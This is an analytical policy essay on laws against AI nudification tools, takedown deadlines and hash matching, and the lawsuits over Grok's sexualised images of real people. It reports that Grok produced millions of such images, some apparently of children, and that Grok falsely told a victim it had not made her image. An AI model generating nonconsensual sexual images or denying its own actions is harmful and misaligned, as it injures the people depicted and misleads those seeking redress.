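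Minnesota's law works much like strict liability, so a company can reduce its liability with any measure that reduces the number of nudified pictures, such as filtering inputs, filtering outputs or blocking users in Minnesota. The EU's test is closer to negligence, so a company with adequate safeguards doesn't need to add more until the state of the art improves or someone reports a new bypass.

To see how this affects lawful users, suppose people make a million edits a day, and 1,000 of them are attempts to nudify someone. The company can choose between a loose filter and a strict one.

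| | Loose filter | Strict filter |
|---|---|---|
| Nudification attempts blocked | 95% | 99% |
| Nudified pictures that get through | 50 | 10 |
| Lawful edits wrongly blocked | 1% | 5% |
| Number of lawful edits blocked | About 10,000 | About 50,000 |
| Highest possible penalty in Minnesota | $25 million | $5 million |

The strict filter prevents 40 more abusive pictures a day than the loose one, but it also blocks about 40,000 more lawful edits, or roughly 1,000 for each abusive picture prevented. If all the users were in Minnesota, the company would have a strong financial reason to choose the strict filter, because it could avoid up to $20 million a day in penalties. Under the EU's test, the loose filter might be adequate, and the company could then consider lawful users' complaints when choosing between the two.

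Whether 1,000 blocked edits are too many depends on what they are. If most are beach photographs that users can edit some other way, blocking them does little harm compared with the harm to 40 people. Blocking does more harm if the filter regularly stops doctors, artists or breast cancer charities from doing their work.

These predictions come from the wording of the laws, and it is too early to see whether developers will respond this way. The EU's prohibitions have applied for only a few days, the appeals court put Minnesota's law on hold after two months, and section 72 had not yet begun to apply in August.

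### Tools made of harmless parts

A purpose test works best when one person builds the whole tool. With open-weight models, an abusive tool often consists of several files from different people. Mai and colleagues give the example of a general inpainting model combined with an adapter that reproduces one person's likeness. Both files have innocent uses, since the inpainting model can repair old photographs and the adapter can put an actress into a fan's film poster.

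Under Britain's offence on nudification tools, the developer of the inpainting model is safe, because a reasonable person would not consider the model to be for intimate images. The adapter's maker is less certain to be safe, because the offence covers things that facilitate the creation of intimate images, even if they don't produce a nude by themselves. Prosecutors would look at the adapter's description, its sample pictures and where its maker posted it. If the maker uploaded it to an ordinary site with clothed samples, prosecutors would have little evidence.

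The person who combines the two files is easier to charge, at least if they then offer the combination to others. If they keep it to themselves, section 99 may not help much because it doesn't criminalise possession, though using the combination to create an intimate image is a crime in England and Wales. For CSAM, section 72 will also cover possessing the combination. Purpose tests can therefore cover the last person in the chain fairly well, but they miss suppliers who don't say what their files can be used for.

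A function test has the opposite problem. The adapter can't nudify a picture on its own, while the owner of the inpainting model has arguably allowed people to use its software to nudify pictures. Minnesota's law might therefore make the developer liable for an ability that someone else's adapter added.

The EU's answer depends on what counts as "significant technical modification", and the Regulation doesn't mention adapters. Training a new adapter looks like modification, even though it is fairly easy. Loading a ready-made one may take only a couple of clicks, so it would be odd to call that significant. If regulators still count loading as significant modification, a company could evade the ban by selling an editor that is harmless on its own and leaving someone else to supply the adapter. If they don't, the developer of the base model has to anticipate what other people's adapters will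 add to it.

Article 5 applies to AI systems, and the AI Act treats a model as only one component of a system. An adapter is an even smaller component, so regulators may find it easier to act against the website or app that combines the parts and gives users a simple interface.

### Evasion, vagueness and overblocking

The face-swap audit that Mai and colleagues cite suggests that a purpose test can miss many services that produce nude images. Face swapping is common in jokes and film effects, but 70% of the 155 services complied with requests for nude images. Prosecutors would have great difficulty bringing cases against those services' operators under the wording in Tennessee or Texas unless the operators advertised nudity or built the services for it, even where the images were of the kinds those laws cover.

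The other two tests would cover many more of them. In Minnesota, each picture could be a violation if it realistically showed an identifiable person. In the EU, the operators could hardly deny that the outcome was foreseeable and reproducible, because the auditors obtained it simply by requesting it.

The audit also suggests that face-swap services can refuse such requests, since 30% of those tested didn't comply. That makes it harder for the rest to argue that a basic filter would be unreasonable. The audit doesn't show that the filters were good, because a service that refuses a plain request may still comply with a disguised one.

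Defenders of purpose tests can reply that people should be able to tell in advance whether they are committing a crime. "Specifically designed" is fairly clear to a programmer, but "reasonable and adequate" is not, and the best filters from last year may be inadequate this year. A small company that can't afford the lawyers and classifiers a large one can buy may block anything that shows skin, or leave the European market, because it can't find out what the law requires. Vague rules can therefore cause overblocking too, even if they are more lenient on paper than Minnesota's.

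This objection is strongest when the penalty is prison. It seems wrong to jail a programmer because a court later decides that a filter should have been slightly better, and a purpose test largely prevents that. The objection is weaker for fines against companies, which already have to judge what is reasonable when they design cars, toys and buildings.

A safeguards test also seems the best fit for general-purpose editors, because it is the only one of the three that distinguishes a careful provider from a careless one whose users make the same number of abusive pictures. Regulators could reduce the test's vagueness by publishing examples of adequate safeguards for common tools, starting with photo editors and face-swap services. They would have to update the examples often, because offenders would read them too.

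## Takedown deadlines and the systems built to meet them

A ban on nudification tools is meant to prevent people from making abusive pictures, whereas a takedown law requires platforms to remove them once someone posts them. In the United States, the main takedown rules are in the Take It Down Act, and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) has enforced them since 19 May 2026.

### The Take It Down Act step by step

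Under the U.S. Congress's *TAKE IT DOWN Act* (2025), a "covered platform" is a website, app or other online service open to the public that meets either of two conditions. It can be mainly a forum where users post their own content, or its regular business can include publishing NCII, hosting it or otherwise making it available. Email and broadband providers are exempt. A service that mainly offers content chosen by its provider is usually exempt too, if any chat or comment feature is incidental, so a newspaper with a comment section probably doesn't have to comply.

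Coverage is less clear in borderline cases. An article in the National Law Review notes that it may depend on which features count as "incidental". In *TAKE IT DOWN Act*, Bushey and Zweifel-Keegan (2026) interpret the test as applying to each service separately, so a company whose main business is something else may still have to comply for one photo-sharing app.

The victim, or somebody she authorises, sends the platform a written request containing:

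- a physical or electronic signature
- enough information to locate the picture
- a brief statement that she believes in good faith that the picture is non-consensual, with any relevant details
- her contact information

Playboy asks for these same four things on its *Report and Remove Nonconsensual Intimate Images (TAKE IT DOWN Act)* page. The Take It Down Act doesn't require proof of identity. American copyright law requires people requesting a takedown to declare under penalty of perjury that they act for the copyright owner, but the Act has no equivalent requirement.

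After receiving a valid request, a platform has 48 hours, including nights and weekends, to remove the picture and make "reasonable efforts" to find and remove "known identical copies". The law firm Orrick says in *Nonconsensual Intimate Images Online* (2026) that the meaning of "reasonable efforts" is unclear. The FTC's guidance for businesses sounds stricter. Under it, platforms "must find and remove" duplicates, and victims don't have to report each one.

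The maximum civil penalty is $53,088 per violation. Reed Smith's *Covered platforms are you ready to take it down* points out that a platform's exposure depends on how the FTC counts violations. A missed picture with 10,000 views could cost about $531 million if each view counted separately, but almost nothing for a large platform if the picture counted once. Victims can complain to the FTC, but this part of the Act does not let them sue the platform.

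Two legal questions could limit the duty. The first is whether it covers deepfakes. The better reading is that it does, because the Act defines a "digital forgery" as a kind of "intimate visual depiction". The FTC reads the Act this way too. But a court could infer that platforms don't have to remove forgeries. The Congressional Research Service's *The TAKE IT DOWN Act* (2025) notes that the criminal part of the Act mentions both terms, while the removal part mentions only "intimate visual depictions".

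The second question is whether Section 230, the general liability protection for online services, still protects a platform that ignores a removal request. The Act doesn't address this. The FTC could argue that Congress must have intended an exception, since a removal duty would achieve very little if platforms could ignore it without liability.

### What the FTC has done so far

Shortly before the deadline, the FTC's chairman, Andrew Ferguson, wrote to fifteen large companies, including Alphabet, Meta, Reddit, TikTok and X, to remind them of their duties. The FTC also opened a website for complaints when enforcement began (FTC, 2026).

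On 20 May, the FTC sent warning letters to twelve companies that offer nudification tools. According to the FTC's letter template, staff had "reason to believe" that each company ran a covered platform and had failed to give people a way to request removal. The letters were not a formal determination that any company had broken the law. In September, the FTC's *How to report a platform that doesn't take down your intimate images* (2026) still invited complaints.

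The FTC does not appear to have sued or settled with any company under the removal rules yet. Its investigations are normally confidential, so some may be under way. Other agencies have acted against whole websites. *Progress! Enforcement of the TAKE IT DOWN Act Gathers Momentum* (2026), by NCOSE, an American group that campaigns against sexual exploitation, reports that the Justice Department and the Department of Homeland Security seized two domains, CFAKE.com and SOCFAKE.com, for spreading sexual deepfakes.

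### Whether an image generator has to comply

A standalone image generator, which shows each picture only to the user who asked for it, is probably not a covered platform. It isn't a forum, and a general-purpose generator isn't in the business of supplying NCII. The removal process also applies only to pictures "published on" the platform. A picture that only the user has seen is hard to call published, and the woman it shows can't report it because she doesn't know it exists.

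A generator with a public gallery is more likely to be covered, especially if its users mainly browse and comment on other people's pictures.

Nudification sites are harder to classify. The FTC seems to think they "make available" NCII in the regular course of business, which fits the ordinary meaning of those words. A site that never shows one user's pictures to another could still argue that it has published nothing. The warning letters don't settle this question, so a court may have to decide it.

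Even if the FTC is right, the Act gives it limited power over these tools. The violation alleged in its letters is the lack of a removal process. A nudification company could fix that by adding a form and deleting the pictures that victims report, while continuing to make nude images of other people.

British law has a similar gap. According to Osborne Clarke's *Tandem laws expand UK online safety regime with new duties* (2026), the Online Safety Act doesn't apply to an AI chatbot if its users can interact only with the chatbot, it doesn't search multiple websites or databases, and it doesn't generate pornography. The Crime and Policing Act 2026 doesn't itself extend the rules to such services, but it lets ministers do so.

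### Britain, the European Union and India

| Place | Deadline | Copies | Main sanction |
|---|---|---|---|
| US | 48 hours after a valid request | Known identical copies | $53,088 per violation |
| UK | 48 hours after a report | Content that is the same or substantially the same | 10% of qualifying worldwide revenue, or blocking in the UK |
| EU | No fixed number of hours | No general duty to search | 6% of worldwide turnover |
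| India | 2 hours after a complaint | Not mentioned in the two-hour rule | Loss of safe harbour |

Britain already required platforms to remove illegal content swiftly once they knew about it, and the 2026 Act adds the 48-hour limit for intimate images. According to a UK government policy paper, platforms must use "proportionate systems and processes" designed to meet the limit, with an exception that depends on the provider's own assessment. Because the duty concerns systems, one missed image doesn't necessarily breach it. Search engines must also de-index reported images, according to *Letter from Lord Hanson to Lord Davies* (Hanson, 2026).

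The British rule on copies is broader than the American one. MLex's *Online platforms, AI providers face tighter UK duties* (2026) summarises it as a duty to prevent re-upload, and the UK government says it wants victims to have to report an image only once. To support this, ministers must designate a registry that tells internet companies about reported images. Ministers can later require these companies to remove everything on a register and stop users from encountering it.

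It is unclear whether the 48-hour duty has started, because some of the Act's provisions were not yet in force in the version the UK government published. Ofcom, the regulator, is tightening its rules under the Online Safety Act. In September, Ofcom (2026) warned companies that they had only weeks left to adopt measures against the spread of intimate images and deepfakes. In November, it published *Platforms must take stronger action to combat child sexual abuse material online* (2026). The new rules extend hash matching for CSAM to more sites, including pornography services, according to IWF's *Ofcom tightens rules on child sexual abuse imagery*.

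The EU's Digital Services Act lets anyone report illegal content and requires platforms to handle reports in a "timely, diligent, non-arbitrary and objective manner". A sufficiently detailed report can also put a platform's safe harbour at risk, because the platform then knows about the image. The Act gives uploaders more protection than the American law does. Platforms must explain removals, and all but the smallest must offer an appeal. Platforms must also suspend people who frequently file plainly unfounded reports.

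India's deadline is much shorter. Its rules used to give online intermediaries 24 hours to remove intimate images, including artificially altered ones, after a complaint from the person shown or someone acting for them. In February 2026, the government cut this to two hours.

### From report to removal

Suppose a man makes a fake nude from a colleague's holiday photograph and posts it on a social platform. She finds it at 8 p.m. on Monday and presses the report button beside it, which works without an account. The form fills in the picture's address, and she adds her signature, statement and contact details. She gets a reference number, and the platform has until 8 p.m. on Wednesday to remove the picture.

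Most of these features come from the FTC's guidance, which recommends a button on the picture itself, access for people without accounts and a number for tracking each request. The button is useful because it shows victims where to report. Hanna Basha, a lawyer who has represented a victim of intimate image abuse, told reporters that many victims can't find this out, according to IBTimes UK's *New UK Law Requires Tech Platforms to Remove Revenge Porn*.

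The request then joins a queue. Software can move the pictures that most clearly show nudity to the front, and a human reviewer checks whether the picture is intimate and could show the person who complained. The reviewer might compare it with an ordinary photograph of that person. Asking for a passport would stop more false requests, but it would take time and put off victims who don't want to send identity documents to a company that is showing fake nudes of them.

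The shorter the deadline, the more reviewers a platform needs at busy times. Suppose 2,000 requests arrive at once and each takes five minutes, or about 167 hours of work in total. With a 48-hour limit, three or four reviewers working around the clock in shifts could clear them. A 12-hour limit would require 14 reviewers at a time, and India's two-hour limit would require 83. A platform that doesn't keep 83 reviewers on call will probably let software make most of the decisions.

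In the example, a reviewer removes the picture on Tuesday morning. The platform then looks for copies.

### Copies that match and variants that escape

An exact hash is a short code calculated from a file's data. Copies of the same file always have the same code, but saving the picture at a slightly different size changes the code completely. A perceptual hash is calculated instead from what the picture looks like. PDQ, an open-source method from Meta, shrinks a picture, measures its broad patterns of light and dark, and turns them into 256 ones and zeros. Hashes of unrelated pictures differ in about half of those positions. Platforms commonly treat two pictures as a match if their hashes differ in 31 or fewer positions.

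Suppose the man keeps posting. The numbers of differences below are invented, and the last two columns show how the laws would probably apply without a new report.

| What he posts next | Exact hash | Differences out of 256 | Perceptual match | US duty to remove | UK duty to remove |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The same file from another account | Match | 0 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| A screenshot of it | No match | 10 | Yes | Unclear | Yes |
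| A mirror image | No match | 120 | No | Unclear | Probably |
| A new nude made from the same photograph | No match | 40 | No | No | Unclear |
| A new nude in a different pose | No match | 125 | No | No | Probably not |

The platform can catch the mirror image by also storing a hash of the mirrored picture. The new nude from the same photograph is harder to catch. Inpainting changes only the clothed area, so the beach, the face and the light stay the same, and a looser limit of 45 differences would catch it. But the original holiday photograph shares those features too, so with the looser limit the platform might also delete that innocent picture from the victim's own account.

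No sensible limit would catch the last picture. It shows the same woman and does her much the same harm, but the hashing software treats it as an unrelated image. She has to find it and file another report, which starts a new 48-hour deadline, while a man with an image generator can make another variant in under a minute.

Face recognition could find some of these variants. The platform would store a template of the victim's face and flag any nude picture that matched it. It would have to scan the faces in everyone's uploads, or at least in those that appear to show nudity, and it might flag pictures of other people who look like her. Neither the American statute nor the FTC's guidance calls for this.

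Shared databases extend hash matching to other platforms. StopNCII, a service from the British charity behind the Revenge Porn Helpline, lets adults calculate a hash on their own device, so they don't have to send anyone the picture. Participating companies then look for matches. NCMEC runs a similar service, Take It Down, for pictures of people taken when they were under 18. The FTC encourages platforms to share their hashes with both services but doesn't require it. These databases work well for a leaked photograph that keeps reappearing, but less well for deepfakes, because an abuser can replace a blocked deepfake with a new one.

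A database of hashes can also contain mistakes. Somebody could submit the hash of a lawful picture they want to suppress, and the database's operators couldn't tell, because they never receive the picture itself. A platform should therefore look at a matched picture before removing it, at least the first time.

### The dispute over wrongful removal

Critics of the Take It Down Act think it will cause platforms to remove lawful pictures. *First 'Take It Down Act' Sentencing Puts Man Behind Bars* (Cole, 2026) reports that free-speech advocates have warned that the strict 48-hour deadline could lead to misuse and censorship. The Congressional Research Service adds that the Act gives the person who posted a picture no way to challenge a good-faith removal.

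The incentives support these critics' argument. If a reviewer thinks there is even a 1% chance that refusing a request will lead to a penalty for one violation, the expected cost of refusing is about $531. Removing a lawful post loses the platform perhaps a few cents in advertising. The Act also shields the platform from claims over good-faith removals, as long as the circumstances made the posting appear unlawful. Someone who wanted to remove an adult performer's advertisements or a newsworthy photograph could therefore file a false request and often succeed.

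The Act offers some protection against wrongful removals. A platform breaks the law only if it fails to "reasonably comply", so carefully refusing a doubtful request should be safe. But a platform that isn't sure how the FTC will judge its refusals may remove the content anyway. The Act doesn't require platforms to publish how many requests they receive or refuse, which will make it difficult to tell how often wrongful removals happen.

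Victims' advocates answer that delay does more damage than a mistaken removal. "Why 48 hours and not 24 or even 12?" asked Basha, who said that every hour online compounds the harm. A platform can restore a lawful picture the next day, but it can't retrieve an intimate image from people who have saved it. Stricter identity checks would also mainly burden real victims, who may be frightened, young or unable to prove that a fake body isn't theirs.

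This is a good argument for removing pictures quickly, but not for leaving uploaders without a remedy. Without delaying removal, a platform could tell the uploader why the picture was taken down and restore it if an appeal succeeds. Penalties for knowingly false requests would also deter some abuse, though vague penalties might scare off victims who are unsure of the law. The argument for speed is weaker for a two-hour deadline than for a 48-hour one, because two hours leaves little time for anyone to look at the picture.

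### How much a takedown duty changes the generator

A company that runs both a social platform and an image generator has a strong reason to make the generator refuse requests for abusive pictures. Each abusive picture that users make and post can lead to a report, a review, a search for copies and possibly a penalty. If 1,000 such pictures a week were reported and each cost $20 to handle, the company would spend about $1 million a year on them. Refusing the requests would avoid most of that cost and would also prevent the variants that hash matching misses.

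The company can also trace a reported picture to the account and prompt that produced it, ban the user, and train its filters on the wording that got through. If the victim agrees, the company can block further edits of her face.

When the platform and the generator's developer are separate companies, the platform alone pays for the removals. The platform often can't tell which model made a picture, and the developer never hears about the report. Giving the developer the platform's hashes would help only a little. The developer of a closed generator could use them to block edits to pictures that had already been reported, but not to stop the generator from making new ones, and an open-weight developer can't prevent either.

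The evidence so far is consistent with these incentives, though it doesn't test them. The FTC recommends forms, tracking numbers and hash matching in its guidance, and demands a removal process in its letters to nudification companies. A company could do all of this without changing what its model can generate.

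## The Grok lawsuits and investigations

Elon Musk's companies run both the social platform X and the image generator Grok, so in theory they have a strong reason to make Grok refuse to produce sexualised pictures of real people. Yet in the winter of 2025–26, Grok produced such pictures on a very large scale, and the lawsuits that followed are the main test so far of a developer's liability for what its image model produces. Grok's developer, xAI, became part of Musk's rocket company SpaceX in February 2026 and was renamed SpaceXAI in July. Most of the information below about its conduct comes from people who are suing it, and American courts have not yet ruled on their claims.

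### An image editor inside a social network

xAI launched Grok Imagine, an image and video generator, on 4 August 2025. It came with a "spicy" mode that an xAI employee said could "do nudity". The *Class Action Complaint* (2026) that the lawyer Sophia Rios filed against xAI the following January alleges that this mode often undressed women without being asked. A reporter who requested pictures of Taylor Swift, and did not ask for nudity, reportedly received topless videos.

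In the Consumer Federation of America's *Urgent request for investigation into xAI’s “Grok Imagine”* (2025), sent ten days after the app launched, a coalition of consumer groups asked state attorneys general, federal prosecutors and the FTC to investigate it. The federation's *Renewed and Updated Request for Investigation and Enforcement into Grok* (2026) describes the app at that time as a standalone product with some obstacles to using real photographs.

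Paying X users could already tag the @grok account under a post and tell it to alter the picture. xAI opened this feature to everybody on 24 December 2025. Without using any other tool, a stranger could now find a woman's holiday photograph and ask Grok to put her in a bikini, and Grok's own account would publish the result as a public reply under her post.

The trend may have begun with consenting adults. Baldocchi's *Defective by Design* cites the detection company Copyleaks, which believes adult performers first used Grok to make sexual pictures of themselves. Other users then realised the same requests worked on anyone.

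### How many images Grok made

| Source of the estimate | Period | Sexualised images | Average per hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Center for Countering Digital Hate | 11 days from 29 December | About 3 million | About 11,400 |
| *New York Times* | 9 days | At least 1.8 million, of women | About 8,300 |
| Analysis cited by attorneys general | 24 hours in early January | About 161,000 | About 6,700 |
| A one-hour count | 1 hour in early January | 7,751 | 7,751 |

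The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, took a random sample of 20,000 pictures from the roughly 4.6 million that Grok had posted. It classified about 65% of the sample as sexualised and about 0.5% as sexualised pictures that appeared to show children. Scaled up to all the pictures, that gives estimates of 3 million sexualised pictures, including 23,000 that appeared to show children. The first estimate has little sampling error, but the second rests on only about 100 pictures, so chance alone could move it by about a fifth in either direction. Judging whether somebody in a picture is 17 or 19 adds further uncertainty.

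The *New York Times* estimated that at least 41% of 4.4 million images most likely contained sexualised imagery of women. The Illinois Attorney General's *Attorney General Raoul Demands Action from xAI* (2026) gives the 24-hour figure, which concerns images "identified as sexually suggestive". The estimates differ by less than a factor of two, which is reassuring given that they use different definitions and cover different hours.

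None of them counts NCII. A researcher looking at a picture usually can't tell whether the person in it consented, or was already wearing a bikini in the original photograph. Many of the pictures showed people in underwear or swimwear rather than nude, which some intimate-image laws don't cover.

Musk wrote on 14 January that he was "not aware of any naked underage images generated by Grok", according to KTVZ. His statement doesn't directly contradict the estimate of 23,000 sexualised images of children, because a picture can sexualise a child without showing the child naked.

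### What xAI changed, and when

| Date | Pressure on xAI | Change at xAI |
|---|---|---|
| 14 August 2025 | Consumer groups ask for an investigation | |
| 24 December | | Image editing on X opens to all users |
| 5 January 2026 | Consumer groups renew their request | |
| 8 January | | Image editing by @grok limited to paying users |
| 10–11 January | Indonesia and Malaysia block Grok | |
| 12 January | Ofcom opens an investigation | |
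| 14 January | California opens an investigation | Limits on editing real people, and blocking by location |
| 15 January | Ashley St. Clair sues | |
| 16 January | California sends a cease-and-desist letter | |
| 23 January | 35 attorneys general write to xAI; first class action | |

Grok could still make these pictures after the paywall was introduced. Free users received a message that image editing was "limited to paying subscribers", with a link to subscribe. The *Class Action Complaint* alleges that xAI turned the abuse into a product by doing this. It also cites researchers who estimated that Grok was still making 1,500 such images an hour on 9 January. If that number is comparable with the earlier 6,700, output had fallen by more than three-quarters, which fits poorly with the complaint's claim that requests "did not slow down". A paywall also gives a company payment details that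 could help identify an abuser.

On the night of 14 January, X's safety team announced two further measures. The Grok account would no longer edit photographs of real people to show them in revealing clothing, and X would block users from generating such pictures in places where they are illegal. Musk posted at about the same time that Grok should allow upper-body nudity only of "imaginary adult humans (not real ones)", and that this would vary with the law in each region.

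Tests after xAI announced its restrictions gave mixed results. Baldocchi reports that the Associated Press found that a free X account in California could still produce nonconsensual images. If the editing limit applied everywhere, the test showed it didn't work. But the plaintiffs in the class action describe the new policy as applying only in some places, in which case it might not have covered a Californian account. They concede that the policy reduced the number of such images in Britain, but allege that it did nothing in the United States. Ten months later, Virginia's investigators still got inconsistent results.

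The paywall came two days before the first ban, so the Indonesian and Malaysian bans cannot have caused it. OPB's *Sexual images from Elon Musk’s AI chatbot harmed consumers* (2026) nevertheless describes it as a response to those bans and to investigations elsewhere. Threats of official action might have caused it, but politicians and newspapers in several countries were also condemning Grok by then, and xAI had an obvious commercial reason to charge for a popular feature.

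There is better evidence that law influenced the blocking by location, since xAI tied the measure to whether the pictures are illegal. Bad publicity alone would not explain why a company protects women in one country and not in another. Publicity might explain why xAI acted that week, but California and Ofcom had also opened investigations within the previous three days, so it is hard to say whether the publicity or the investigations influenced the timing.

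None of these January changes followed a court ruling, and xAI announced all of them before St. Clair filed the first major lawsuit. The company may have expected the suit, however, because her lawyer had told it she intended to go to court. The sequence suggests that prohibitions on the images, backed by regulators, probably affected where xAI added safeguards, but it provides very little evidence about the effect of damages claims.

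### The people suing

Ashley St. Clair, a political commentator who has a child with Musk, sued xAI in a New York state court on 15 January. According to Baldocchi, she alleges that Grok made sexualised images of her as an adult and as a child, and continued after promising to stop. She also alleges that X retaliated by cutting off the income from her account. She asked the court to bar further images. The case moved to federal court almost immediately, according to C.A. Goldberg's *Filed* (2026), a post by her lawyers' firm.

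xAI sued her in return. It argued that X's terms of service required her to bring any dispute in Texas. Her lawyer, Carrie Goldberg, said she had never heard of a company suing somebody for giving notice of a lawsuit.

The class action followed on 23 January in San José, California. Its first plaintiff, a woman from South Carolina, had posted a fully clothed photograph of herself on 2 January. The next morning she found that Grok had publicly posted an altered version showing her in a revealing bikini. She reported it to X several times a day. When she complained to Grok, it replied that it had not made the image and could not edit images. X removed the picture on the third day, after more than a hundred people had seen it. She missed about five hours of work without pay.

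Three more people have since joined her. One is a man who says Grok altered a shirtless photo of him. Another says she learned in February that police had arrested her father on CSAM-related charges, and alleges that he used Grok to sexualise pictures of her as a minor. X never published those images, and she is not alleged to be an X user (KQED's *Elon Musk’s AI Company Asks San José to Halt Lawsuit*).

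That difference matters because xAI wanted to move this case to Texas too. It argued that the three plaintiffs who use X had clicked "Got it" on a notice about new terms and kept using their accounts. A person who never used X is unlikely to have agreed to its terms. Eric Goldman, a law professor, called the choice of court "judge shopping".

In September, Judge Casey Pitts refused to transfer the case or pause it during related criminal proceedings (Law360's *Grok-Maker Can't Get Deepfake Suit Paused Or Transferred*). He had already let the plaintiffs keep their names secret because their fears of retaliation were reasonable (Law360's *XAI Can't Unmask Jane Does In Deepfake Suit, Judge Says*). These procedural rulings affect a developer's expected liability because many victims would drop a claim rather than attach their name to a sexual image or travel to a distant court.

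Two other suits concern children. In March, three young people from Tennessee, two of them still minors, filed a separate *Class Action Complaint* (2026) in the same federal district. Another suit alleges that xAI trained its models on abuse images. If the plaintiffs can prove this, xAI's own handling of the data would be at issue, and the company couldn't defend itself by saying that a user chose the prompt. But a model can combine lawful sexual images of adults with ordinary pictures of children, so a generated image that resembles abuse doesn't prove that the model was trained on abuse images. The plaintiffs would need evidence about the training data.

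### Defect, negligence and nuisance

The January class action combines many legal theories, which would reward different safeguards.

| Claim | What plaintiffs must mainly show | What it rewards |
|---|---|---|
| Defective design | A safer design was feasible, and the risks outweighed the benefits | Filters, and no automatic public posting |
| Negligence | xAI failed to take reasonable care against foreseeable harm | Keeping up with competitors' precautions |
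| Public nuisance | xAI unreasonably interfered with a right of the general public | Reducing the total amount of abuse |
| Use of likeness | xAI used a person's image for commercial gain without consent | Not selling the ability |
| Consumer deception | xAI misled consumers about safety | Accurate promises, or fewer promises |

To support their design defect claim, the plaintiffs allege that OpenAI and Google filter sexual material out of their training data and check finished images before showing them, while xAI did neither properly. They also say xAI could have prevented Grok from posting edited pictures publicly and enabled it to delete its posts when the person depicted asked. Neither change would cost much or require altering the model itself.

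The plaintiffs' most specific evidence is a set of instructions that xAI publishes and gives to Grok before a user's request. They include the line "you have no restrictions on adult sexual content or offensive content". Other instructions prohibit CSAM, but the complaint alleges that none told Grok to avoid deepfakes of women. The line shows that xAI deliberately permitted adult sexual material, but not that xAI wanted pictures of real people, because it could refer to fiction.

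The plaintiffs overreach when they allege that any one of the missing safeguards would have prevented all the images by itself, because prompt filters and image classifiers both make mistakes. They don't need such a strong claim, since a court only has to find that the defect was a substantial factor in the harm.

xAI could argue that Grok is a service, to which product liability doesn't apply. American courts are still working out when software counts as a product. In a 2025 case over a teenager's suicide, a federal judge in Florida let product claims against the chatbot company Character Technologies proceed where they concerned the app's design rather than ideas expressed in its conversations. An image editor's missing filter seems to fit on the design side of that line.

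The plaintiffs allege, in the alternative, a manufacturing defect, meaning that the product departed from its maker's design. This theory fits software awkwardly because every user reaches the same model. It would help the plaintiffs more if xAI argued that it never meant Grok to make these pictures.

The negligence claim depends less on whether Grok is a product. The consumer groups' August 2025 letter and the press reports about Taylor Swift help show that harm was foreseeable. But most of the injury is emotional, and a developer's duties are more limited for that kind of harm. The lead plaintiff's lost wages are also far less than the cost of a federal lawsuit.

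Public nuisance traditionally covers harms such as a blocked road or a polluted river. St. Clair and the class both use the theory, which appeals to plaintiffs because a court can order the defendant to abate the nuisance for everyone. But privacy looks like a right each person holds separately, rather than one the public shares. Courts have also been wary of extending the theory to products. In 2021, for example, Oklahoma's Supreme Court refused to apply it to the marketing of opioids.

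Plaintiffs can sue under California's right of publicity without proving emotional harm. The law allows at least $750 for each person whose likeness a company knowingly used to advertise or sell something, plus the profits from that use. If a class of 100,000 people won, it would receive at least $75 million. To win, they would have to show that xAI used their likenesses to sell Grok, which is different from showing that it sold a tool other people used on their photographs.

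### Section 230 and Grok's own images

Section 230 may bar all these claims. Under the statute, a court may not treat an online service as the publisher or speaker of information provided by "another information content provider". The service itself counts as a content provider if it is "responsible, in whole or in part, for the creation or development" of the information.

If a user makes a deepfake elsewhere and uploads it to X, Section 230 protects X from most claims about displaying it, because someone else created the image. When a user asks Grok to make the image, xAI's model generates it. St. Clair argues that whatever Grok generates and publishes is xAI's own creation, and that Section 230 therefore doesn't apply.

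xAI's natural defence is that users supply both the photograph and the instruction to undress it. On this view, Grok resembles a photo editor or a search engine that carries out its user's wishes, and the unlawful part comes from the user.

*Fair Housing Council v. Roommates.com* (2008) shows how courts might approach this. The website required people to state their sex and sexual orientation, then used the answers to match them as flatmates. The federal appeals court that covers California denied protection for those questions because the site had materially contributed to the alleged discrimination. The court did protect the site for an open comment box, where users decided what to write.

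Grok looks more like the questions than the comment box. A user who types "remove her clothes" supplies the idea, but the model generates the body, and the body's realism makes the picture harmful. xAI's defence is even weaker where "spicy" mode added nudity nobody had requested, because the idea didn't come from the user either. The user contributes more when the prompt describes every detail and the model only follows it.

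If xAI's model made the picture, X Corp., which operates the platform, can also argue that a different company provided it. The companies' common ownership and Grok's integration into X weaken that argument, but they don't automatically make the two companies a single content provider.

Plaintiffs can also avoid the question of who created the picture by challenging the product's design. In *Lemmon v. Snap* (2021), parents sued over a fatal car crash, claiming that a Snapchat feature that displayed a user's speed had encouraged reckless driving. The same appeals court held that Section 230 did not bar the claim because it concerned Snap's conduct as a product designer rather than as a publisher. The claim that Grok lacked a filter similarly concerns product design, while the claim that X took three days to remove a picture is closer to a claim about publishing.

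No court appears to have ruled on Section 230 in a damages suit over Grok's images. Two proposals in Congress would have narrowed the immunity it gives platforms, but neither became law. In 2023, Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal proposed removing the immunity from claims based on generative AI. This would have exposed AI companies to lawsuits regardless of how careful they were, though plaintiffs would still have had to prove their claims. In the House, the Intimate Privacy Protection Act of 2024 would have made a platform's immunity depend on taking reasonable steps against intimate-image abuse, giving platforms a safe harbour and a reason to adopt the safeguards the bill listed.

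Defenders of Section 230 worry that without it, companies might refuse lawful requests for fear of lawsuits. That is a real concern for a general chatbot that answers millions of questions about living people. It is less persuasive for digitally undressing people in photographs, which has few lawful uses and where the person harmed often has no connection with the service.

### The cities and states

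Government lawyers have mostly relied on consumer protection law. Baltimore sued the companies on 24 March 2026, asking for civil penalties and an injunction (City of Baltimore, *Complaint*, 2026). The city alleges that xAI deceived people by promoting Grok as a safe, general-purpose assistant (Insurance Journal, 2026).

California had announced its investigation earlier, on 14 January (Bloomberg Law's *Musk’s xAI Faces California AG Probe Over Grok Sexual Images*, 2026), and two days later demanded that xAI immediately stop the creation and distribution of NCII and CSAM. The following week, attorneys general from 31 states, three territories and the District of Columbia asked xAI how it would prevent Grok from producing such images, delete existing ones and act against the users responsible. They also wanted people on X to be able to stop Grok from editing their pictures (D.C. Attorney General's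 *Attorney General Schwalb Demands That X Stop Flood of Nonconsensual, Sexually Explicit*). New York's attorney general said safeguards must "do more than place NCII creation behind a paywall" (Caribbean Life's *AG James targets xAI over troubling Grok content*).

On 23 November, Virginia and Oregon became the first states to sue over Grok's sexual deepfakes, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *Virginia and Oregon sue Musk's SpaceX over Grok's sexual deepfakes*. California's investigation had therefore not led to a state lawsuit by then. SpaceX had told investors in October that Virginia might take action.

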